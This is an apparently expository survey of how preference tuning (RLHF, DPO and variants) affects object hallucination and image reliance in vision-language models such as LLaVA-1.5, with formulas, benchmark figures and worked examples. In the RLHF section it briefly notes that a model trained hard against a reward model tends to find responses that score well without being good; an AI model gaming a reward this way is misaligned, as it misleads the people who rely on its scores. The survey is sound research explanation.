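# Does preference tuning change how much a vision-language model relies on the image?

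## How vision-language models are built and tuned against hallucination

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can ask it to describe a photograph or to answer a question about it. These models often describe things that are not in the picture, and researchers use the term "hallucination" for any statement that the image does not support. One common remedy is preference tuning, which trains a model to favour one response over another for the same input, usually the one with fewer hallucinations.

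Suppose a photo shows a table with a knife, a bowl and a cup, but no fork. The base model, which has not yet been preference-tuned, describes a knife and a fork, probably because the two often appear together in its training data. After preference tuning, the model no longer mentions a fork. Tuning may have made its descriptions depend more on the image, so that the absence of a fork makes the model less likely to write "fork". Or it may have taught the model to name fewer objects regardless of the image, and the fork happened to be one of those it dropped. The new caption would be the same in either case. A photo that does contain a fork can help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that depends more on the image should mention the fork, while a model that only names fewer objects may still leave it out.

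### From image to words

Most models in this literature have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. A projector, a small network, converts those vectors into image tokens that a language model can process alongside ordinary words. The language model then writes the response.

Much of the direct evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model released in 2023. It combines the language model Vicuna with the vision encoder of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*). The encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. It has about 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in the language model.

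The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image *m*, a question *q* and a response *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid m,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the image, the question and everything written so far ($y_{<t}$). The image and the preceding words therefore both influence every token, and they can make different tokens more likely. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) show this in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, using a picture of a knife and a plate and a sentence that breaks off after "knife and". When they added some noise to the picture, "fork" became more likely than the correct "plate". With still more noise, "pixel" became the most likely word, presumably because the noise was now the most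 conspicuous thing in the image. Even the wrong answers depended on the image here, so a hallucination doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the picture.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, was the first widely used way to tune on preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ that agrees with their choices. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained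 hard against it tends to find responses that score well without being good.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, the first large multimodal model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators picked the more hallucinated of two responses, and the reward model also received image captions, which made it harder to exploit. LLaVA-RLHF is now mainly of historical interest. In a comparison in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026), 9.8 percent of the objects it named on one benchmark were hallucinated, compared with 7.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference tuning.

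Most later work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, set out the step that makes this possible. If a model π* is the best possible solution to the RLHF problem, one can work backwards from its probabilities to the reward that it must have been maximising:

$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}+\beta\log Z(m,q)$$

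The term *Z* is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the image and the question. Both responses in a pair share those, so *Z* cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right)$$

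- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the base model.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- Each fraction measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began.
- β sets how closely the model has to stay to the reference. A small β lets it move further.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 0.139 and the loss drops to about 0.626.

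The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed in *MDPO* that the chosen response often does lose probability during training. All four probabilities use the same image *m*, so DPO never compares the same response under different images. Later objectives try to add this comparison.

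### Where the preference pairs come from

What a model learns from DPO therefore depends on how the chosen responses consistently differ from the rejected ones. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues divide that difference into the behaviour people want, shallow habits that happen to accompany it (such as a preference for certain words), and random variation in phrasing. The DPO loss cannot distinguish the shallow habits from the desired behaviour.

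Annotators took responses from a model called Muffin and corrected only the hallucinated segments, so the original and corrected versions matched everywhere else. The resulting dataset covers just 1,400 prompts, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per response. Objects account for 41 percent of the corrections, and positions and numbers for most of the rest. The training loss gives the corrected segments extra weight.

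HA-DPO replaces the human editor with GPT-4. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had a model describe images that already had detailed annotations, and GPT-4 used the annotations to find and fix the errors. The chosen responses therefore sounded like GPT-4 and the rejected ones like the original model. After training on these pairs, the model repeated the same word or sentence. GPT-4 then rewrote both responses in the same style, and the model stayed fluent when trained on the new pairs.

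POVID works in the opposite direction. This method, from Zhou and colleagues (who gave the knife-and-plate example), starts with answers assumed to be correct and has GPT-4V insert plausible errors, such as adding fishing poles to a description of two men in a boat. A later stage adds rejected text that the model itself produces when given a noisy version of the image. The weakness is in the supposedly correct answers, which come from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, an instruction set that a language model wrote from text annotations. The RLHF-V paper argues that data made this way inevitably contains hallucinations.

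Other methods sample several responses from the model and, without editing them, pick a better and a worse one. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split each response into single claims, turned each claim into a yes/no question and put the questions to another open model. They preferred the response with fewer rejected claims. They also filtered the pairs until the average difference in length was under one word. It mattered that both responses came from the same source. When they replaced the chosen responses with human-corrected ones, which were more accurate, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions containing a hallucinated object rose from 10.1 to 25.7 percent. They suspect that the human text introduced shallow patterns for the model to learn. The scoring rule gives no credit for correct claims, so a vaguer response can beat a more informative one of the same length.

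CHAIR-DPO, introduced in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025), has a similar bias. The method samples two responses, runs an object detector over the image, and prefers the response with the lower CHAIRi, the share of object mentions that name something absent. A response that names only one object therefore gets a perfect score if that object is in the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 cut hallucinated objects from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, but it also reduced the share of real objects covered from 48.7 to 46.6 percent.

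Calibrated self-rewarding (CSR) uses the model to grade its own responses, with help from a second model, CLIP. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, score each sentence as a weighted sum of the probability the model assigns to it and a CLIP score, from 0 to 100, for how well it matches the image. The responses with the highest and lowest totals become the preference pair. The CLIP score makes the grade depend on the image, but CLIP has the same kind of vision encoder as the model in training, so both are likely to miss the same small or blurred objects.

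Nearly all of these results are for LLaVA-1.5 or models of its generation, but Nam and Jeong also tested their method, ViPSy, on newer ones. ViPSy gives the model a list of objects that other checks have confirmed, samples responses with that list as a guide, and has a larger model pick the best and worst grounded responses. The average of five hallucination rates fell from 25.2 to 3.7 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 9.5 to 8.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 8.7 to 6.8 on InternVL3.5-8B. The newer models started with lower rates, but their relative reductions were also far smaller, so the large reductions in the LLaVA-1.5 papers are a poor guide to what the same tuning does for a more recent model.

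### Which parts of the model the tuning can change

Most of these recipes use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices in selected layers. Sarkar and colleagues' method HALVA, which also trains on inserted errors, freezes the vision encoder and the projector and trains only the language model. The version of HA-DPO for InstructBLIP-13B also trains only layers inside the language model.

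With the encoder and projector frozen, the language model receives exactly the same image tokens for a given photo as it did before tuning. If the encoder blurred a fork into the tablecloth, preference tuning can't recover it. Tuning therefore can't improve vision in this narrow sense, but it could still increase dependence on the image, because the language model may learn to give those unchanged tokens more weight relative to the preceding words.

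Some recipes also tune the parts of the model that process the image. POVID's settings include a learning rate for the projector, so tuning can change the image tokens. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, notes that a method called OPA-DPO puts LoRA weights in the vision encoder. ViPSy updates the encoder too, and Nam and Jeong tested whether it had improved by training simple classifiers on its output. With eight examples per class, accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection rose slightly, from 59.3 to 60.0 percent. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same tuning cut the share of hallucinated objects from 7.9 to 1.8 percent, and most of that drop probably came from something other than the improved encoder.

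### How researchers count hallucinations

CHAIRi and object recall are the basic measures for captions. Both compare the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image, usually drawn from the 80 object categories of COCO, a large set of annotated photos:

$$\text{CHAIRi}=\frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{present objects named}}{\text{all present objects}}$$

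Suppose the list for the photo of the table is table, chair, knife, cup and bowl, and the caption reads: "A knife lies on the table beside a cup. A fork rests next to the knife." The caption contains five object mentions, counting "knife" twice, and one of them, "fork", is wrong. CHAIRi is therefore 1/5, or 20 percent. The caption names three of the five objects present, so recall is 60 percent. If the caption were shortened to "A knife lies on the table", CHAIRi would drop to 0, the best possible score, but recall would drop to 40 percent.

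Repetition also improves the score, because each further mention of the real knife makes the fork a smaller share of all mentions. Lee found that 57 to 65 percent of object mentions on one COCO test set repeated a category that the caption had already named. Lee therefore also counts each object only once per caption, which makes the fork one of four objects, or 25 percent. On that test set, the base LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent and a recall of 80.5 percent, and all four tuned versions in the study named fewer objects. The related CHAIRs score is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

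AMBER applies the same ideas to 1,004 images of its own. It reports a CHAIR score, the share of real objects mentioned (Cover), and the share of responses with any hallucination. It also has a separate set of yes/no questions. Object HalBench uses COCO images again, with eight prompts that ask for a detailed description.

MMHal-Bench tests models on 96 questions rather than on captioning. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human answer and a few object labels. In the RLHF-V work, Yu and colleagues found those labels too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people judge the hallucinations instead.

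POPE consists of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a COCO image. Half concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, or because they are common across the dataset, or (in the hardest set) because they often appear alongside objects in the picture. A model that always answers yes scores 50 percent, so accuracy is more informative alongside the share of yes answers. When Zhao and colleagues tested the older model MiniGPT-4 on the random set, it answered yes 98.7 percent of the time and scored 51.1 percent. After HA-DPO, it answered yes 42.2 percent of the time and scored 86.1 percent. The model may have begun to use the picture, but if it already gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability when the object was there, a uniform push towards "no" could have produced much of the same gain. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not have this bias towards "yes", went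 from 89.6 to 90.5 percent.

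## What it means for a model to rely on an image

Image reliance is how much the probabilities of a model's responses change when the image changes and the text stays the same. Comparing these probabilities with and without the image can distinguish a model that has begun to use the image from one that has learned to answer "no" more often, which POPE accuracy cannot do.

### Measuring the effect of the image

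Take a response $y$, an image $m$ and the accompanying text $x$ (the question $q$ in the earlier formulas). The log-likelihood ratio compares the probability of the response given the image with its probability from the text alone:

$$\ell(y;m,x)=\log\pi(y\mid x,m)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A positive value means the image makes the response more likely, a negative value means it makes the response less likely, and zero means it makes no difference. Suppose a caption for the photo of the table breaks off at "a knife and a". From the text alone, the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.6 and "cup" 0.1. With the photo, these become 0.4 and 0.3. The log ratio is log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 for "fork" and log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.10 for "cup". The photo shifts both probabilities in the right direction, but "fork" is still more likely, so a model that always writes the most likely word will hallucinate a fork.

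*BTS* (Shin, 2026) distinguishes a negative ratio for "fork" from one close to zero. The caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image in both cases. When the ratio is negative, the image made "fork" less likely, but not by enough to keep it out of the caption, whereas a ratio near zero means the image had almost no effect on the word.

Because a model writes one token at a time, the ratio for a whole response is the sum of the ratios for its tokens:

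$$\ell(y;m,x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Many of these terms are close to zero for harmless reasons. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, note that a model needs no picture to supply a preposition, or to finish "peanut butter" once it has written "peanut bu". They also found that the image's influence on the next token fades as LLaVA's captions get longer, while hallucinated objects become more common. Shin saw a similar trend in 50 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Shin's score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the image has little effect on the prediction and the text alone already favours the word. For content words, the average rose from 0.34 in the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the fiftieth.

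Some of that fading is harmless too. In one of Favero and colleagues' captions, "kitchen" was very likely even without the image, because the words before it had already described one. The image still contributed to "kitchen" by shaping those earlier words. A ratio for "kitchen" alone misses this contribution, which a ratio for the whole response includes.

To score a model on a given image and question, rather than one response, one can average the ratio over the responses the model would give:

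$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)}\big[\ell(y;m,x)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses it to score single tokens and equates it with the information the image adds about the next token. *MIRL* (2026) instead measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty (its entropy). The two measures can give different results for the same image. If the text alone gives "fork" a probability of 0.9 and "spoon" 0.1, and the photo reverses those probabilities, the model is as uncertain as before, so the entropy measure is zero. The KL divergence is about 1.76, which better reflects that the photo changed the answer.

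### What counts as having no image

Strictly, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is an average of the model's probabilities over all the images that could have come with the text, which cannot be computed. *VLIS* (2023) approximates it with one black and one white image. Shin deletes the image tokens from the input and notes that the result only approximates the true average. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, mainly use a black image and use random noise as a check.

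These substitutes are not interchangeable. Shin compared two of them using contrastive decoding, a method that favours tokens that are more likely with the image than under a baseline. On the hardest set of POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6 percent with ordinary decoding, 84.5 percent with a no-image baseline and 80.7 percent with a noisy-image baseline. The no-image baseline changed 54 answers, only 19 of which the noisy-image baseline also changed. Shin used a different correction strength for each baseline, which may explain part of the gap.

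Without the image, a model's answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on benchmark questions with the images removed. The model did worse when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was asked the question as though the image were there.

Refusals cause a further problem with newer models. Hong and Quan found that, when given a black image, the Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or pointed out that the image was blank in 93 to 98 percent of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered anyway in 72 percent. A refusal is very different from an ordinary answer, so the KL divergence is large whenever a model refuses, even if its answer to the real photo was a guess. One can avoid this by scoring a fixed pair of responses, such as "yes" and "no", instead of letting the model write freely, or by using a different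 real photo instead of a black image.

### The text term and the image term

DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so the useful quantity is the effect of the image on that difference. Rearranging the definition of the ratio gives $\log\pi(y\mid x,m)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+\ell(y;m,x)$. Writing this out for the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and subtracting, splits the margin $G$ between them into two parts:

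$$G=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,m)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{text term}}+\underbrace{\ell(y_w;m,x)-\ell(y_l;m,x)}_{\text{image term}}$$

This split comes from *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The text term is the preference the model would have without the image, and the image term is what the image adds. The equation holds for any model because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity, but how the margin divides between the two terms depends on what stands in for "no image".

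That dependence disappears when one compares two images. The text term is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$G(m)-G(m')=\text{image term}(m)-\text{image term}(m')$$

Feng and colleagues say that a model has "across-image insensitivity" when this difference is close to zero even though one of the images fits the chosen response much better. Lee uses a similar quantity to study tuning, calculated on captions written by the base model. It is the average change in probability that tuning causes for words naming real objects, minus the average change for words naming hallucinated objects. Repeating the calculation with a different image in the prompt shows how much of the result depends on having the right image.

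The DPO loss contains no such comparison. In terms of the split, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)$$

where $G_\theta$ is the margin of the model in training and $G_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the frozen reference. Only the total margin appears, so an increase in the text term lowers the loss exactly as much as an equal increase in the image term.

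An invented example shows why that matters. The question is "Is there a fork on the table?" and the photo shows no fork, so "no" is the chosen response and "yes" the rejected one. Before tuning, the text term is −0.5, because the model leans slightly towards "yes" without the picture. The image term is +1.0, so the margin is +0.5 in favour of "no". Tuning could then raise the text term to +1.5 and leave the image term unchanged (model A), or leave the text term unchanged and raise the image term to +3.0 (model B).

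Both models now have a margin of 2.5, so each gives "no" about 12 times the probability of "yes". With β = 0.1, the bracket in the DPO loss becomes 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. The loss is about 0.598 for both models, so it does not favor either one.

Now replace the photo with one that does contain a fork, and assume for simplicity that the image term keeps its size and changes sign. A positive margin still favours "no":

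| Model | Text term | Image term, first photo | Margin, photo without a fork | Margin, photo with a fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| A | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | +3.0 | +2.5 | −3.5 |

Model A still favours "no", which is wrong, while Model B favours "yes" by about 33 to 1. The base model also got the second photo right, so the tuning that made A more confident about the first photo made it wrong about the second. A learned what Wang and colleagues call an unconditional preference, meaning that it favours one response over another whatever the image shows.

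A shift in the text term isn't always harmful. In this example, a model answers both photos correctly whenever its image term is larger in magnitude than its text term. If a model starts with a strong lean towards "yes", few images can outweigh it, and moving the text term closer to zero makes the answer depend on the image more often. This may be what happened when HA-DPO removed MiniGPT-4's bias towards "yes".

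Feng and colleagues argue that increasing the margin under the correct image directly improves visual grounding. Model A is a counterexample, since its margin grew from 0.5 to 2.5 with no change in the image term. Their training objective also compares responses across images, so this problem applies mainly to the part it shares with ordinary DPO.

### Reliance, accuracy, perception and attention

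A model can be right without relying on the image. Suppose there is a knife on a table, and a model asked whether there is one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both with and without the photo. The answer is correct, but the log-likelihood ratio is zero. Asadi and colleagues found that correct guesses are common on real benchmarks. They gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. They also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from that benchmark, it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

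These scores show that text is often enough to answer the questions. They don't show that the frontier models ignore an image when they have one, because a model could use the image to reach an answer that it would also have guessed without it. A changed answer is hard to interpret too. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of models including Qwen3-VL-32B with and without images. When a model answered confidently both times but differently, the paper labelled the case ambiguous, because the mere presence of an image might have triggered a different guess. Testing several real images helps, because if the answer keeps changing to match what each image shows, the presence of an image can't be the whole explanation.

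Accuracy and reliance are still related. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Shin used the log-likelihood ratio of each POPE answer to predict whether it was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher ratio 78 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 50 percent by chance. A low ratio is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but the relationship is too weak to use accuracy as a measure of reliance.

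A model can rely on an image and still misread it. Suppose a blurry photo of a spoon raises the probability the model gives to "fork" from 0.3 to 0.8. The log ratio is about +0.98, so the model relies heavily on the photo, but it mistakes the spoon for a fork. Preference tuning that increased the image term in such a model could make the error worse.

Conversely, a model can register something about the image without using it. Hong and Quan trained simple classifiers on the internal states of nine open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. In every model, the best classifier distinguished a real image from a black one at least 99 percent of the time. Yet in 18.6 percent of 9,000 tests, blanking the image clearly made statements such as "the image is completely black" more likely but had little effect on the model's answer. That share depends on the cutoff for "little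 effect". The classifiers show only that the models registered a missing image, which is much easier than reading the details needed for an answer.

Attention weights control how much information each token takes from the others, and researchers often plot them over a picture to show where a model was "looking". Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether tightly focused attention goes with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation between correctness and the number of separate regions receiving attention was 0.001. The attended regions still mattered, since masking the 30 percent of patches with the most attention cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA and 11.3 points on PaliGemma. The masking experiment, unlike the shape of the attention map, is evidence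 about reliance because it changes the image and measures what happens to the answers.

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still give a wrong answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B on altered pictures, such as animals with three legs, and found that it often attended to the relevant region but still gave the wrong count. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary visual questions. Attention determines where information comes from, but later layers can still give more weight to prior knowledge, such as the fact that dogs normally have four legs.

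A low hallucination rate is just as weak a sign of reliance. A model that captions every photo "This is a picture of a scene" never names an absent object, and its output doesn't depend on the image. By contrast, in Feng and colleagues' AMBER results, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned 78.0 percent of the real objects, compared with 51.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but 75.1 percent of its responses contained at least one hallucination, versus 36.4 percent of LLaVA's. Gemini could hardly have named that many of the right objects without using the images, but it also made more claims that could be wrong.

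### Three ways to lower a hallucination rate

Preference tuning can therefore reduce hallucinations in three ways. It can shift the text term, making the model less likely to mention a fork whatever the photo shows. It can increase the image term, so that whether a fork is present has more effect on what the model writes. Or it can lead the model to make fewer claims, so that it leaves out the fork and several other objects but would still answer a direct question about any of them as before.

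A model can make fewer claims without writing less. Lee found that LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned with RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer captions than the base model (93 words on average, up from 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 per caption, down from 3.2).

The three explanations predict different results when researchers remove the image, change it, or count the real objects in a caption:

| What tuning changed | Image removed | Counterfactual image | Object recall |
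|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted text term | The new preference remains: the model still favours "no fork" | The preference stays much the same, so the model may deny a fork that is now there | Falls for the objects that tuning discourages; other objects may not change |
| Larger image term | The new preference disappears, and the model chooses as the base model would | The preference reverses with the picture, more strongly than in the base model | Stays the same or rises |
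| Fewer claims | The model still names fewer objects than the base model | Captions contain fewer false objects but often omit the new one; direct answers change little | Falls across many kinds of object |

The prediction about how a larger image term affects recall is the least certain. The image term is a difference between two ratios, so it can grow because the image supports the true statement more strongly or because it counts more strongly against the false one. A model that only gets better at rejecting forks that aren't in the image won't necessarily mention more of the forks that are.

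A model can also rely on the image when deciding what to leave out. If it learns to omit objects it can't make out, it will leave out a half-hidden fork but still mention one in plain view. Its recall falls, but what it omits depends on the image. A model that stops after naming three objects could show the same fall in recall, so recall alone can't distinguish the two models.

A single tuning run can also combine these changes. Feng and colleagues' method includes a training term meant to strengthen the effect of the image, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B it cut the AMBER CHAIR score from 7.8 to 1.9. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 51.0 to 46.7 percent, which they attribute to the model becoming more cautious and avoiding uncertain statements. Measuring how much of such an improvement comes from caution would require comparing the tuned model with a base model that mentions equally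 few real objects. They tested the method only on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5.

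## Why multimodal models lean on text before preference tuning

Preference tuning is short and comes at the end of training, so a model's text term and image term come mostly from earlier stages. After those stages, many vision-language models give text more weight than the image, which researchers call modality imbalance. In older work on classifiers, *Modal Aphasia* (2025) explains, the phrase means that one type of input outperforms the others when a network trains on all of them together. That work describes in detail how one input can crowd out another, but it is less clear how much of it applies to today's models.

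### How one input crowds out another

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips. A network given only the video frames reached 72.6 percent accuracy. Adding the soundtrack lowered this to 71.4 percent, and adding a record of motion as well lowered it to 70.0 percent. These drops are odd because the larger networks could have matched the smaller one by ignoring the extra inputs.

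They traced the loss to overfitting. The audio part of the network overfitted the most and the video part the least, so no single training schedule suited both. Their remedy, gradient blending, gives each input its own loss and weights the losses by

$$w_i\propto\frac{G_i}{O_i^2}$$

Here $G_i$ is how much the loss on held-out data falls over a stretch of training, and $O_i$ is how much the gap between training loss and held-out loss grows. If two inputs generalise equally well but one overfits twice as fast, that input gets a quarter of the other's weight. With these weights updated during training, accuracy rose to 75.8 percent.

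Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed instead that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from faster, and then stops learning from the other. They tested this on hand-gesture videos, using a network with a colour branch and a depth branch that exchange information. The network learned to use depth almost exclusively. The colour branch lost 63 percent of its accuracy when cut off from the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1 percent when cut off from the colour information.

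Their clearest example pairs a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. The colour nearly determines the digit in the training data, but not in the test data. A network trained on the grey images alone scored 99 percent, while one trained on both scored 45 percent, presumably because it learned colour more quickly. When they added training steps that sped up learning from the neglected input, the score rose to 91 percent.

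The loss function helps to explain why the slower input falls behind. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) and its follow-up, *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), describe the mechanism: the stronger input lowers the loss, and a lower loss leaves a smaller gradient for the other input. Take a yes/no question, and let the text contribute $t$ and the image $v$ to the log-odds of the correct answer. The loss is $-\log\sigma(t+v)$, and the training signal that reaches the image part is

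$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v}=1-\sigma(t+v)=1-p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Imagine 100 training photos of tables with a knife, 95 of which also show a fork. At the start $p$ is 0.5, so the signal is 0.5 for every photo. The text part soon learns to give "fork" a probability of 0.95. The signal then drops to 0.05 for the 95 ordinary photos and rises to 0.95 for the five exceptions, which averages out at 0.095, about a fifth of what it was. Half of that comes from just five photos. The image part can still learn, but it learns slowly, and if training ends early it stays under-trained.

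Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a stronger result for a simplified network that encodes each input with one layer and adds the outputs. Trained from random starting weights, such a network learns properly only from the inputs whose features happen to match those weights better. Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this result. When they fed a network two copies of the same input, neither copy had a consistent advantage over many runs.

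### What carries over to vision-language models

These results are for networks that learn from all their inputs jointly, usually from scratch. Huang and colleagues explicitly leave out pretrained encoders, and Wang, Tran and Feiszli say that work with pretrained features is not comparable to theirs. LLaVA-1.5 starts with a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model, so random starting weights can't have determined which input it relies on more. Its language model had already learned from text before it received any images, which gave text an advantage. The older theory is therefore better as an analogy than as a proof about these models. *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) cites a survey that still lists large pretrained models as an open direction for this research.

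There is some direct evidence of imbalance in larger models. The same paper cites a finding that gradients for language tokens are about ten times as large as those for vision tokens. *Pareto LoRA* (2026) reports that text gradients strongly dominated in three of four tasks during instruction tuning of Emu2. However, Emu2 also generates images, so this compares a text-generation loss with an image-generation loss, and LLaVA has no image loss. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing training recipes tend to widen the performance gap between text-centred and vision-centred inputs.

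*PDMP* (2026) argues that training should let the better-performing input dominate instead of balancing the inputs. Relying on the text is sensible when it contains the answer, so tests are more useful when the text and image point to different answers.

### What models do when text and image disagree

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models questions about photos, documents, mathematics problems and web pages, and added a short text to each. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Their text preference ratio counts only questions on which the model gives different answers from the image alone and from the text alone:

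$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}$$

The two quantities on the right are the shares of questions on which the model, given both sources, repeats its text-only or its image-only answer. With wrong descriptions of everyday photos, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with wrong text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
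| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o have similar ratios, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost far more accuracy, probably because the ratio leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text. The ratio also varied by task. GPT-4o's was 49 percent on mathematics and under 1 percent on recognising the brand behind a web page. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only lowered its average ratio from 16.8 to 14.2 percent.

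These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do not show a consistent preference for text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model two false passages that supported different answers, one as text and the other as an image of text. Their score runs from −100, when the model only follows the text, to +100, when it only follows the image.

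On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever passage came last, scoring −69 when the image came first and +74 when the text did. Eight of the 13 models switched in this way on that dataset, and six did on another. LLaVA-v1.6-7B followed the text in either order (about −95 both times), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image (+79 and +85). Deng and colleagues found the opposite effect of order in Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when the text came first. These results show no clear general rule, and models may respond differently to a picture of a passage than to a photo.

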